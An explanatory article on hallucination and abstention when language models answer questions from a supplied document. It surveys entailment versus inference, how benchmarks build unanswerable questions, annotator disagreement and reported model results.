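# Hallucination and abstention when language models answer questions from a document

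## Answering questions from a supplied document

Document-grounded question answering is the task of answering questions using only a supplied text. For example, a lawyer might paste a contract into a chatbot and ask how long the notice period is, or a company might connect a language model to its staff handbook. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, counts this task among the most common business uses of large language models. Roig writes that the model should answer from what is in the documents, "and only what is in them". When the document does not contain the answer, the model should say so, which is called abstention. Models often supply an answer anyway. Researchers call this hallucination, a term that covers anything in an answer that the document does not support.

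A language model takes in text and continues it. The text it can take into account at once is its context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). To ask about a document, a user or a program places the document and the question in that window, usually with an instruction to keep to the document, and the model generates an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a probability distribution over text. In these terms, a date in the document becomes a likely, but not certain, continuation when the question asks for it. Ordinary generation has no step that compares the answer with the document or blocks a name that appears nowhere in it, and what the model learned in training still affects every word.

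### Three questions about a library

A very short invented document is enough to show the range of cases:

> The Harrow Street library opened on 4 May 2021. It is closed on Mondays. Its reading room seats 40 people and its children's room seats 15.

"When did the library open?" is a direct question, because the date is in the text. "How many people can sit in the two rooms together?" is an inferential question, because the total of 55 is not in the text but can be found by adding 40 and 15. "Who designed the library?" is unanswerable. The building presumably had an architect, and a sentence naming one would read naturally, but the document doesn't indicate who it was.

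Entailment separates these cases. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. The Harrow Street document entails that the library opened in 2021 and that the two rooms seat 55. It contradicts the claim that the library opens every day. It neither entails nor contradicts the claim that Ana Ruiz designed the building. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of models that override the document they are reporting on without saying so, includes a prompt for judging whether a document supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither.

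Some researchers write prompts that cover all three kinds of question. The prompt in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), a study of how models handle long texts, tells the model to look for the answer in a story. If the story does not state the answer, the model should give one that can be "directly and clearly inferred", and if none can be, it should reply "Not mentioned in the text or story." Deciding how clear an inference has to be is harder than the prompt suggests.

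Whether a question is answerable depends on both the question and the text. In *Explainable Semantic Text Relations*, Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues (2025) describe a text by the set of questions it can answer, and they change that set one fact at a time. They have GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite a passage about the Apollo space programme without the mention of Project Mercury. The new version no longer answers "Which program came before Apollo?", but it still answers the other four questions on their list. Conversely, adding a sentence that names the architect to the Harrow Street text would turn the unanswerable question into a direct one.

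### Where the text comes from

Somebody chose the Harrow Street document and put all of it in the model's context window. Many systems in use have to find their text first. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step picks passages from a large collection and passes them to the model with the question. In agentic retrieval, the model runs its own searches, often several in a row.

When a system has to search for the document, it can fail before the model writes anything. If the search returns a page about a different library, the context window will not contain the opening date of the Harrow Street branch, even though the collection does. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 supposedly unanswerable questions in six languages and found that some were plain factual questions that lacked an answer only because retrieval had not fetched an article containing it.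 A model that abstains in this case responds correctly to the text it was given, but the user still does not get the date. A test of the whole system cannot distinguish search errors from reading errors unless someone also checks what the search returned.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to label whether each context was sufficient, meaning that it held enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. The model labelled 55.4% of cases insufficient on Musique, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some drop is desirable, since the retrieved text made more questions answerable. But the models tested, all from 2024, often gave a wrong answer when the passages were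 insufficient and they should have abstained.

A closed-book question comes without a document, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for their first author's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. To mark such an answer, a grader needs a record of the facts from another source. To decide whether the model should have abstained, the grader also has to guess what it learned in training, which can't simply be looked up. In the Harrow Street example, the document settles both points, because no reader could identify the architect from its three sentences, whatever they had learned elsewhere.

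### Faithful to the document, or true in the world

An answer is faithful if the document supports it and true if it matches the facts, and it can be one without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but still a hallucination, because the question was about the document.

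Terminology varies. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) uses "faithfulness hallucination" for answers that depart from the supplied text and "factuality hallucination" for answers that depart from the facts. Bang and colleagues prefer not to call factual errors hallucinations. They argue that if a model's training data ended in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, the model is out of date but has not invented anything.

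Researchers can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether an answer is a hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on general factual questions might accept it. They propose that every test specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In document-grounded question answering, the document takes precedence.

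The remaining case is a document that does not contain the answer. Under the formal definition in Liu and colleagues, an answer is a hallucination if it contains a claim that is false by the chosen standard, while a claim that the standard leaves open is only "unknown". This definition would not count an invented architect for the Harrow Street library as a hallucination, because the document does not make Ana Ruiz false. One could stipulate that the document is complete, as they do for the news article in their summarization example, but a complete Harrow Street document would imply that the library had no architect. The older rule from summarization research, which they also describe, is simpler to apply. It counts content that the source does not support as a hallucination, even if the content is correct.

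The document-only rule can seem harsh, since someone who wants to know who designed a library may be glad of the right name wherever it came from. Joren and colleagues largely share that view. Their ideal model combines the passages with its own knowledge, and they count an answer as correct when it matches the reference answer. By that measure, models were right in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context, sometimes from memory and sometimes through lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Many of those answers would fail under the document-only rule. The rule makes most sense where the source matters as much as the fact. For example, a lawyer reading a summary of a contract cannot tell which clauses came from that contract and which came from the thousands of similar contracts in the training data.

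### What can happen to an answer

Once a test has both answerable and unanswerable questions, a response can turn out in five ways.

| Question | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When did the library open? | "On 4 May 2021." | Correct answer |
| How many can sit in the two rooms? | "40." | Wrong answer |
| How many can sit in the two rooms? | "The document does not give this." | False refusal |
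| Who designed the library? | "The document does not name a designer." | Correct abstention |
| Who designed the library? | "Ana Ruiz." | Fabrication |

"Refusal" in this table means abstention, and some researchers call a fabrication a missed refusal or missed abstention. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) sorts responses along similar lines, by whether the question was answerable and how the model responded. The table covers only the reply to the question asked, so a response such as "It opened on 4 May 2021, to a design by Ana Ruiz" would fall in the top row even though the claim about the designer is a hallucination.

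A single accuracy figure combines these rows. Suppose a test has 60 answerable and 40 unanswerable questions, and three models each score 80%. The first answers all 60 correctly but fabricates answers to 20 of the other 40. The second never fabricates but refuses 20 questions whose answers are in the text. The third also never fabricates, but it misreads the text on 20 answerable questions. A reader can recover from a false refusal by looking in the document, but may put a wrong opening date on a poster without checking it.

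In Roig's tests of 35 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), two models had similar overall scores but fabricated answers at very different rates. With about 32,000 tokens of documents in the window, Llama 3.1 70B scored 69.76% overall and Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B scored 70.96%. On questions that a single document answers, they scored 89.95% and 87.10%. But Llama fabricated answers to 53.04% of the questions about things missing from the documents, compared with 25.99% for Qwen. Llama offset this by doing better on questions that combine facts from several documents, scoring 72.55% against Qwen's 50.63%. Both models are old now, but any two models with different strengths could have similarly close overall scores.

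Counting correct abstentions as successes is sensible, but a model can still score well while refusing answerable questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines accuracy this way and reports hallucination and abstention alongside it. In its 50-question test, the proposed method for making models abstain reached 96–98% accuracy, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still refused 10% of the answerable questions when using it. In another of the paper's tests, abstaining is correct for all 100 questions, so a program that always abstained would get full marks.

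Many tests give no credit for abstention. Kalai and colleagues describe the usual scheme, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scheme, a model that guesses when uncertain will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains, so developers who train models to raise these scores encourage guessing.

### From guaranteed answers to missing ones

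The best-known early test of this task could not reveal fabrication, because its questions were all supposed to have answers. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the answers. They collected 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage, which makes marking easier than for free-form answers. Other workers later answered the questions set aside for testing, and 2.6% of those questions were marked unanswerable by at least one worker.

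The test was easier than it looked because every question was guaranteed to have an answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) pointed out in *Know What You Don't Know* that a system could pick the span that seemed most related to the question without checking whether the text supported it. Their new version, SQuAD 2.0, added 53,775 unanswerable questions that people had written to resemble the answerable ones, and it gave full marks for abstaining on them. Aperstein and colleagues list several other collections from the period that included unanswerable questions, among them Natural Questions (2019), which Google built from real search queries.

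The systems of 2018 still answered by choosing a span of text from the document or declining to choose one. Such a system, asked who designed the Harrow Street library, might have returned "Harrow Street", which is wrong but comes from the document. A model that generates its answer can produce an architect, a firm and the year of the commission, none of them in the document, in a sentence that looks just like a correct one.

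## Separating direct questions from questions that need inference

Before grading an answer as correct or fabricated, a test maker has to decide whether the document supports it. This is easy for questions about the Harrow Street library's opening date, which the document states, and its architect, whom it doesn't mention. Questions that need inference are harder. The answer to "Is the library open on Sundays?" seems to be yes, since the document gives Monday as a closing day and mentions no other. "On which weekday did it open?" has a definite answer, Tuesday, which follows from the opening date, but most readers would need a calendar to work it out.

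### Entailment and plausibility

Formally, a text entails a claim only if the claim is true whenever the text is. The claim that the library is open on Sundays fails this test, because everything in the document, including the Monday closing, could still be true if the library also closed on Sundays. Readers assume it is open because a writer who knew of a second closing day would normally have mentioned it. Linguists call this kind of inference an implicature.

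Researchers who build tests rarely use the formal definition. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, quote a looser one from Dagan and colleagues (2006), in which a text entails a claim if a typical reader, using common background knowledge, would infer that the claim is "most likely true". By that definition, the document probably does entail that the library is open on Sundays. Zaenen and colleagues had argued in 2005 that the task should limit the use of world knowledge and clearly separate entailment from implicature. Manning replied in 2006 that annotators should judge as they naturally would, because systems should model the inferences people make in practice. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, later datasets mostly followed Manning's approach.

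That works well enough for modelling everyday reading. It works less well for detecting hallucination, because invented content is usually plausible too.

Many plausible answers come from abduction, choosing the explanation that best fits the facts. Asked why the library closes on Mondays, a reader might suggest that the staff work on Saturdays and take Monday off. That explanation fits the document, but a budget cut would fit it too. An abduced conclusion can be false even when the text is true, whereas an entailed one cannot.

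Some recent tests reward abduction. *Inferential Question Answering* (Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) introduces QUIT, a dataset built from 7,401 questions and passages made of clues. One question asks which Spanish-speaking footballer holds the most titles. The passage describes a player from Argentina who played for Barcelona, won the World Cup and received several Ballon d'Or awards, and the expected answer is Lionel Messi. The clues are enough to identify Messi, but none of them is about who holds the most titles, so the reader has to suppose that the passage describes the person the question is about. This is a fair test of puzzle-solving, but a model told to answer only from the document could reasonably abstain.

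### Kinds of inference

The question-answer relationship scheme, which Taffy Raphael developed for classrooms in the 1980s, sorts questions by where the answer comes from. The answer to a "right there" question is in one place in the text, and the answer to a "think and search" question is spread over several. "Author and you" questions need both the text and what the reader already knows, and "on my own" questions need no text at all. *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments* (Ma, Flor and Wang, 2025) uses a finer scheme for an American school reading test, with categories for references, links between sentences, and outside knowledge. Tests of language models also include questions that need arithmetic or counting.

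**Resolving references.** One of their passages states that ships have carried passengers since prehistoric times and continues, "That is the first kind of public transportation." To name the first kind of public transport, the reader must work out what "that" refers to. The Harrow Street document requires the same step because its sentence about Mondays uses "it" instead of the library's name, but most people would still call "On which day is the library closed?" a direct question. Some datasets test this skill on its own, including Quoref, which *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) uses.

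Some questions can be answered only by combining sentences. For example, one passage states in separate sentences that fewer cars are on the road when many people share a vehicle, and that fewer cars make less pollution. Explaining why public transport is good for the environment requires both sentences.

**Arithmetic and counting.** If a document says that one room in a library seats 40 people and another seats 15, adding the numbers gives the capacity of the two rooms. The sum answers "How many people can the library seat?" only if no other room has seats. Similarly, a set of passages entails a total count only if the passages list every item and no item appears twice under different names.

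**Using common knowledge.** The question about the opening weekday belongs in this category. The date and the calendar together entail a single answer, and anyone can check the calendar. Other questions in the category allow more than one answer. Ma and colleagues give a passage about white pizza, which has no tomato sauce, and ask for "a possible reason" for the name. The word "possible" makes the question fair. If it asked for the actual reason, the expected answer would be a guess, because the passage does not explain the name and the cheese is white too.

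Experts can apply such categories fairly consistently. Two of the authors independently sorted 192 questions from the school test and agreed on 86% of them, with a kappa of 0.83 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement). Getting a language model to write questions of a given type was harder. GPT-4o wrote 357 questions, of which 93.8% were good enough to use, but only 42.6% were of the requested type. Test makers who use a model to generate inferential questions therefore need to check that the questions require inference.

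Datasets that label inferential questions separately define inference differently. *SCOP* (2025) accepts a question only if it splits into smaller ones that the document can answer without outside knowledge. It rejects "Who is the grandpa of Thomas Nabbes?", because the reader has to know that a father's father is a grandfather, and also questions about which of two things is older. But 2WikiMultihopQA, a 2020 dataset described in *ConRAG* (2026), defines its "inference" questions with 28 rules, one of which is about fathers and grandfathers. *PustakAI* (2025) sorts 739 textbook questions into factoid, inferential and other, and puts questions whose answers draw on several paragraphs under "other". Mozafari and colleagues also treat combining passages as separate from their task. Two models' scores on "inferential questions" are therefore comparable only if they come from the same dataset.

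### How the rule changes the score

Test makers settle these cases in their instructions to annotators. The table shows how three possible rules apply to five questions about the Harrow Street library. In the table, all three allow simple addition, although the SCOP rule might not.

| Question | Text alone | Text and common knowledge | Whatever is most likely true |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it open? | 4 May 2021 | 4 May 2021 | 4 May 2021 |
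| How many can sit in the two rooms? | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| On which weekday did it open? | Unanswerable | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Is it open on Sundays? | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Yes |
| Who designed it? | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Unanswerable |

Suppose a bold model answers "4 May 2021", "55", "Tuesday" and "Yes", and abstains on the designer. If answers must come from the text alone, it has fabricated answers to two of three unanswerable questions (67%). If common knowledge is also allowed, it has fabricated one of two (50%), and if plausible answers are accepted too, it has fabricated none. A cautious model that answers only the first two questions never fabricates, but it wrongly refuses none of two answerable questions under the first rule, one of three under the second and two of four under the third. With the same answers throughout, the cautious model makes no errors under the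 strictest rule and the bold model makes none under the loosest.

A real test would include many clear cases, so the rule would matter less. It still needs to appear in both the model's prompt and the annotators' instructions, because "answer only from the document" leaves unclear whether the model may use a calendar. For most purposes, it seems most sensible to allow common knowledge but not guesses. Someone who asks for the weekday would be annoyed if the model abstained, but someone who travels to a closed library on a Sunday because the model guessed it was open would be more annoyed.

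### Marking the evidence

Test makers can also have annotators mark the text that supports each answer. In *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) did this for QASPER, a collection of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. They had 25 people write questions after reading only a paper's title and abstract, so the writers did not know whether the paper answered them. Another 51 people then used the full papers to decide whether each question was answered, mark the smallest set of paragraphs, tables or figures that contained the answer, and write a short answer. They also noted whether each answer was copied from the text, a yes or no, or in their own words.

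These labels record the form of an answer, not the reasoning behind it. An annotator might copy a phrase after comparing three sections, or paraphrase a single sentence. The marked evidence is a better guide to whether a question needs inference. Among answerable questions whose evidence was all text, 55.5% drew on more than one paragraph. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), which kept 4,303 of the questions after filtering, puts the share at 43%. Some of these answers still need no inference, because a list of datasets can run over two paragraphs.

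For 3% of the answerable questions, the answer was "no" because the paper did not mention something, so there was no evidence to mark. This inference can be reasonable for a research paper, since researchers who had tested a system on a second language would probably have reported it. It would be much less reasonable to conclude from three sentences about Harrow Street that the library has no café.

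### Removing the evidence

If an answer depends on the marked passage, deleting that passage should make the question unanswerable. Aperstein and colleagues apply this idea by removing single facts from a text. They also check that a language model can still answer questions about the remaining text, in case the edit removed too much. If a model still gives the same answer after the deletion, the document may state the fact elsewhere, or the model may have known or guessed it. QASPER's documents may well contain such duplicates, since annotators who found several adequate paragraphs were told to prefer the earliest.

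In *MuSiQue* (2021), Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether a question really takes several steps by removing information. They started with single-step questions from five collections based on Wikipedia, and joined two when the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other. For example, they combined "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The resulting 24,814 answerable questions take two to four steps, and each comes with 20 paragraphs, most of them distractors.

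A question that seems to need two steps can sometimes be answered in one. Trivedi and colleagues found a question in an older dataset, HotpotQA, about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A model is meant to identify Kurt Vonnegut and then find his novel, but it can skip the first step because the supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel.

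They describe the problem by comparing two probabilities. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *k* steps with probability *pᵏ*. Let *r* be the probability that it gets the last step right without the earlier answers. With *p* = 0.9 and four steps, working through every step succeeds about 66% of the time. If *r* is 0.7, skipping to the last step succeeds more often. A good multi-step question therefore needs *r* to be lower than *pᵏ*.

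To find such questions, they blanked out the earlier answer, which turns the second Namibia question into "Who succeeded ___?". They then trained models to answer the blanked questions from the right paragraph and nine distractors, and discarded the questions that the models could still answer. Only 26.5% of the second-step questions passed this test. They also gave models the first questions without any paragraphs and discarded those that the models mostly got right.

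The finished test was hard for models of the time. On a sample of 125 questions, the most common answer among three human annotators scored 78.0 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answer, while the best model in the study scored 49.8 on validation questions held out from training. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use the questions, for example in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026). The filter is also dated, since a newer model might find shortcuts that the 2021 models missed. Because each step has its own supporting paragraph, the questions mostly test whether a model can connect facts. They are a weak test of another part of inference, which is telling an answer that follows from the text from one that is only plausible.

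Mozafari and colleagues also used models to label their QUIT passages. They first removed test-set questions that any of six small models could answer without a passage. They then counted a passage as fully relevant if at least one of three models answered correctly from it. This shows that the clues helped, but a model could also have guessed correctly instead of inferring the answer. People checked the answers in the development and test sets, which catches only wrong answers.

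### When annotators disagree

Test makers usually have several people label each question and take the majority view, which works if disagreement comes from carelessness. To test whether it does, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew 500 pairs of sentences from five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair, using a slider to show how likely the second sentence was given the first. Mistakes alone should have scattered each pair's ratings around a single value, but for some pairs the ratings formed separate clusters. A model with several clusters also predicted ratings that the researchers had set aside, so recruiting more annotators would not remove these disagreements. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that about 20% of pairs had a substantial second cluster.

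Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, found something similar with 225 pairs that an older dataset had labelled neutral, meaning that the text neither entails nor contradicts the claim. Five people judged each pair again. All five agreed on only 105 pairs, and in 31 cases the majority switched to entailment. In a document-grounded test, those 31 would have moved from unanswerable to answerable. Annotators were still fairly confident when they split three to two, averaging 4.67 out of 6, compared with 5.39 for unanimous pairs. The researchers chose the pairs to study how labels change when a picture replaces the text, so the 14% that switched may not be typical.

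Annotators disagree most when a judgment requires inference. The annotators for *X-PARADE* (2023) compared paragraphs from Wikipedia articles in different languages and marked each stretch of text as the same, new, or inferable from the other paragraph. Their agreement on whether a sentence contained new information ranged from 0.53 to 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their agreement on inferable information was only 0.16 to 0.25. For example, one paragraph stated that hares fight only in the mating season and linked that season to spring. Not every annotator inferred from this that the European brown hare changes its behaviour in spring, as the other paragraph claimed.

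In most cases, the researchers classed a stretch of text as inferable if even one annotator had labeled it that way, reasoning that this annotator had found a valid inference the others had missed. They reviewed 41 disputed stretches and judged 29 to be inferable, which supports the choice. A majority vote would have classed many of them as new. If the paragraphs had been model answers, a majority vote on the same annotations would have given a higher hallucination count.

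Simple agreement rates can hide this problem. QASPER's annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether a question was answerable, but only about 10% of the questions were unanswerable. Two people who each marked a random tenth of the questions as unanswerable would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In *Do we need to answer that question?* (2026), a study of questions about everyday dialogue, two annotators agreed on answerability 80% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53.

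Asking annotators for their reasons helps. In examples from *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), one person chose neutral because the claim was "nonsensical", and another because looking wholesome does not mean acting discreetly. A test maker would want to discard a nonsensical question but keep one that the text doesn't answer. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes rewriting ambiguous text into clearer versions and judging each separately. For Harrow Street, one version could be "closed only on Mondays" and another "closed on Mondays, among other days". Only the first answers the question about Sunday.

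### Unsupported interpretation in a newsroom test

Distinguishing inference from invention matters even more when a model writes several paragraphs instead of a short answer. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three tools on the kind of document search a reporter might do. The researchers collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States (150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers). Their five queries ranged from a request for the main arguments for a ban to a request for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, with page numbers for the testimony.

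The researchers ran the queries in July and August 2025 on ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites its sources. Gemini took in all the documents at once, while the other two retrieved passages. The researchers planned to run each query with 10, 100 and 300 documents, but ChatGPT accepted no more than 100, so they collected 10 responses from ChatGPT and 15 from each of the others. One researcher then checked all 40 responses sentence by sentence and classified each hallucination by type and severity.

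Twelve responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The results section gives 4 of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT, which swaps the sample sizes in the methods but doesn't change the percentages. Responses with hallucinations averaged 4 each from Gemini, 3 from NotebookLM and 1.5 from ChatGPT. With the sample sizes from the methods, that comes to 36 hallucinations, of which the annotator rated half moderate and 5 (14%) alarming. In one case rated alarming, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that was not in the document it cited.

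Most of the errors were unsupported interpretations. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience" or a filing as meant for lawyers, without support in the documents. They also turned opinions into facts. If a document reports a senator's view that TikTok is dangerous, it entails that the senator holds that view, but not that TikTok is dangerous. Hagar and colleagues also found several fabricated quotations, so their conclusion that the models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations" is slightly overstated. A test made up only of short questions about names and dates would miss most of the errors they found.

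The study is too small to rank the tools. If Gemini and NotebookLM were equally reliable, a gap at least as large as six faulty responses to two would still occur about one time in five. The tools used different models and handled documents differently, so it is unclear from the results why NotebookLM did better. All the queries concerned a single topic. The rates also depend on one person's judgement. A description such as "written for a general audience" is a plausible guess about a newspaper article, and another annotator might have accepted it.

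## Making questions the document cannot answer

To measure fabrication, a test needs questions whose answers are not in the document. "What is the capital of Peru?" qualifies for the Harrow Street document, but it is easy to recognize as unanswerable because the document is about a library. Rajpurkar and colleagues, who built SQuAD 2.0, set two requirements for a good unanswerable question. It should be relevant to the passage, and the passage should contain something that a careless reader could mistake for the answer. "When did building work begin?" meets both requirements, because the document contains a date that could be mistaken for the answer. "Who designed the library?" is relevant but fails the second requirement, because the document contains no person's name.

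Test makers produce questions that the document cannot answer in several ways. Each way can let a model score well without reading closely, or risks producing questions that the document does answer.

### Questions written by people

For each Wikipedia paragraph in SQuAD 2.0, online workers wrote up to five questions that the paragraph could not answer. They saw some answerable questions as examples, and each question they wrote had to have a plausible wrong answer in the paragraph. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the treaty's name, and the plausible wrong answer was the Act.

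The best system of 2018 scored 85.8 out of 100 for word overlap on the original SQuAD and 66.3 on the new version. On the new version, people scored 89.5, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9 because about half of the test questions had no answer. When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the worker's plausible answer about half the time.

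The wording of a question written to be unanswerable can reveal that it is unanswerable. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues found 20 that used an antonym and 9 that added or removed a negation. For a passage about hospital pharmacies outsourcing some of their work, one question asks what they have "never" outsourced. A model trained on many such questions could learn to abstain whenever a question contains "never".

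Another 7 of the 100 turned out to be answerable. If that rate holds for the whole set, a perfect reader would appear to fabricate about 7% of the time, and a difference of a few points between two good models would mean little.

### Real questions without an answer

QASPER's question writers had not read the papers they asked about, so the wording of their questions doesn't reveal whether an answer exists. The question writers for NewsQA (2017) also saw only a summary of each news article. Few of the resulting questions are unanswerable, though. Rajpurkar and colleagues put the share in NewsQA at 9.5%, and found that some of those had wrong labels or asked for things like a summary. Labelling is also slower, because an annotator has to read the whole document to show that a question has no answer, while a single sentence can show that it has one.

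Real questions have other faults. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates that about 25% of natural questions contain a false assumption and more than half are ambiguous. The estimates come from different collections, so they are only a rough guide to the questions a deployed system would receive.

### Swapping the passage

A test maker can also keep an answerable question and change the passage. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) uses a 2023 version of Natural Questions in which Slobodkin and colleagues replaced the paragraph containing the answer with the most similar other paragraph from the same Wikipedia article. One question is when the NBA, the American basketball league, added the three-point line. Its new passage describes a soccer league that also had one.

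The difficulty is choosing how similar the new passage should be to the question. If the two have little in common, a model can abstain because the words don't match. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose passages by word overlap, and the best system scored 83.0, compared with 67.6 on the handwritten questions. If the passage is very similar, it may still contain the answer. Lavi and colleagues checked 25 Natural Questions examples that were labeled unanswerable but that their detector had classed as answerable, and judged 11 of the labels wrong. They examined only cases where the detector and the label disagreed, so the error rate in the full set should be much lower.

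Slobodkin and colleagues treated MuSiQue's multi-step questions similarly, replacing one or more of the paragraphs that a question needs. Other paragraphs it needs can remain. Suppose a question asks who succeeded Namibia's first president. The paragraph that names Sam Nujoma as the first president is replaced, but the one that says Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him stays. The text no longer shows the answer, but a model could still answer "Pohamba", either because it knows who Nujoma was or because the text mentions only one succession.

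The answerable half of such a test can have the opposite fault, with questions that the document doesn't answer. Lavi and colleagues print an example, labelled "answerable", that asks in which county the chess player Ye Rongguang was born. The lines they show give his birthplace as Wenzhou and mention a church in Yongjia County, "near Wenzhou". They don't place his birth in Yongjia County, so a careful model would abstain, and this would be counted as a false refusal.

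### Deleting one fact

Deleting a single fact, as Aperstein and colleagues did with the Apollo passage, gives two nearly identical texts, only one of which contains the answer. Swapping the whole passage changes many things at once.

*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) applied this method to 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives examples in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out enough of the language to translate new examples. The puzzles differ from ordinary documents, but their designers intend them to contain everything a solver needs, which makes it possible to estimate what each example contributes.

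An example's Question Damage Score is the number of questions that need a word found in no other example. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient language related to Sanskrit, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"). Two of the eight questions need that word, so the third example scores 2. If every example in a puzzle scores 0, a solver should still be able to answer all the questions after any one example is deleted. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one example that a solver needed.

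The researchers made two altered versions of each puzzle, one without its highest-scoring example and one without a random example. They told three models to use only the supplied material and to reply "N/A" if it was not enough.

| Model | Abstentions on 106 altered puzzles | Of these, not on the original puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 21 |

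Only the last column could reflect the deletions. Even there, 11 of Claude's 21 abstentions followed targeted deletions and 10 followed random ones, so the abstentions did not track whether the deletion was targeted.

These counts probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Majmudar and Filatova count abstentions by puzzle, but a deletion usually damages only some of a puzzle's questions, so the counts may miss a model that abstained only on those. A solver can also sometimes recover a missing word. One of the damaged Pali questions asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*. The puzzle supplies words for "king", "village" and "god", so a good solver might guess that the remaining word means "is". The other damaged question asks for a Pali sentence containing "is", and no remaining example shows how to write that word.

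Gemini scored 0.88 on this puzzle both before and after the targeted deletion. That is seven of the eight questions right, so it must have answered at least one of the two damaged questions correctly.

The researchers also showed each model the original puzzles, their answers and the altered versions, and asked whether the answers still held. Of the 46 puzzles classed as damaged based on the score, Gemini judged 33 unsolvable, Claude 28 and GPT-5.4 only 23. No human experts checked the labels, partly because the puzzles cover 52 languages.

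TreeCut (2025) generates artificial arithmetic word problems from a tree of linked quantities. Cutting one link on the path to the answer makes a problem provably unsolvable, but these problems read less like real documents.

### Changing the question

Another approach alters the question instead of the document. An early method from 2017 used fixed rules to replace names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with antonyms. When Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested the 2018 systems on such questions, the best system scored 89.6, so these questions were even easier to spot than swapped passages.

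*Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro, 2026) made the changes harder to notice by taking each replacement from the same document. The documents span several pages and include tables and figures. One original question asks which holidays in 2009 had the most driving deaths, and the altered version asks which "timeframe in 2011" did. Both replacements appear in the document, so checking whether the question's words appear there won't reveal the problem.

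Most of the alterations failed to make the questions unanswerable, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a checker, confirmed only 593 of 2,176 altered questions (27%) as unanswerable. People who reviewed the confirmed questions agreed with about 97% of the verdicts. A test maker who skipped this check could end up with mostly answerable questions.

The researchers then showed 12 models the documents in small groups of pages. A model passed a document only if it replied "No answer" every time. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B passed about 60% of the time on one collection and 58% on the other, while OpenAI's o3 passed 24% and 16% of the time. This standard is very hard to meet on long documents. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass a document with ten groups of pages only 35% of the time. Scored page by page, o3 was right 66% and 74% of the time. Models did particularly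 badly when the alteration changed a word for part of the document, such as "figure" to "table".

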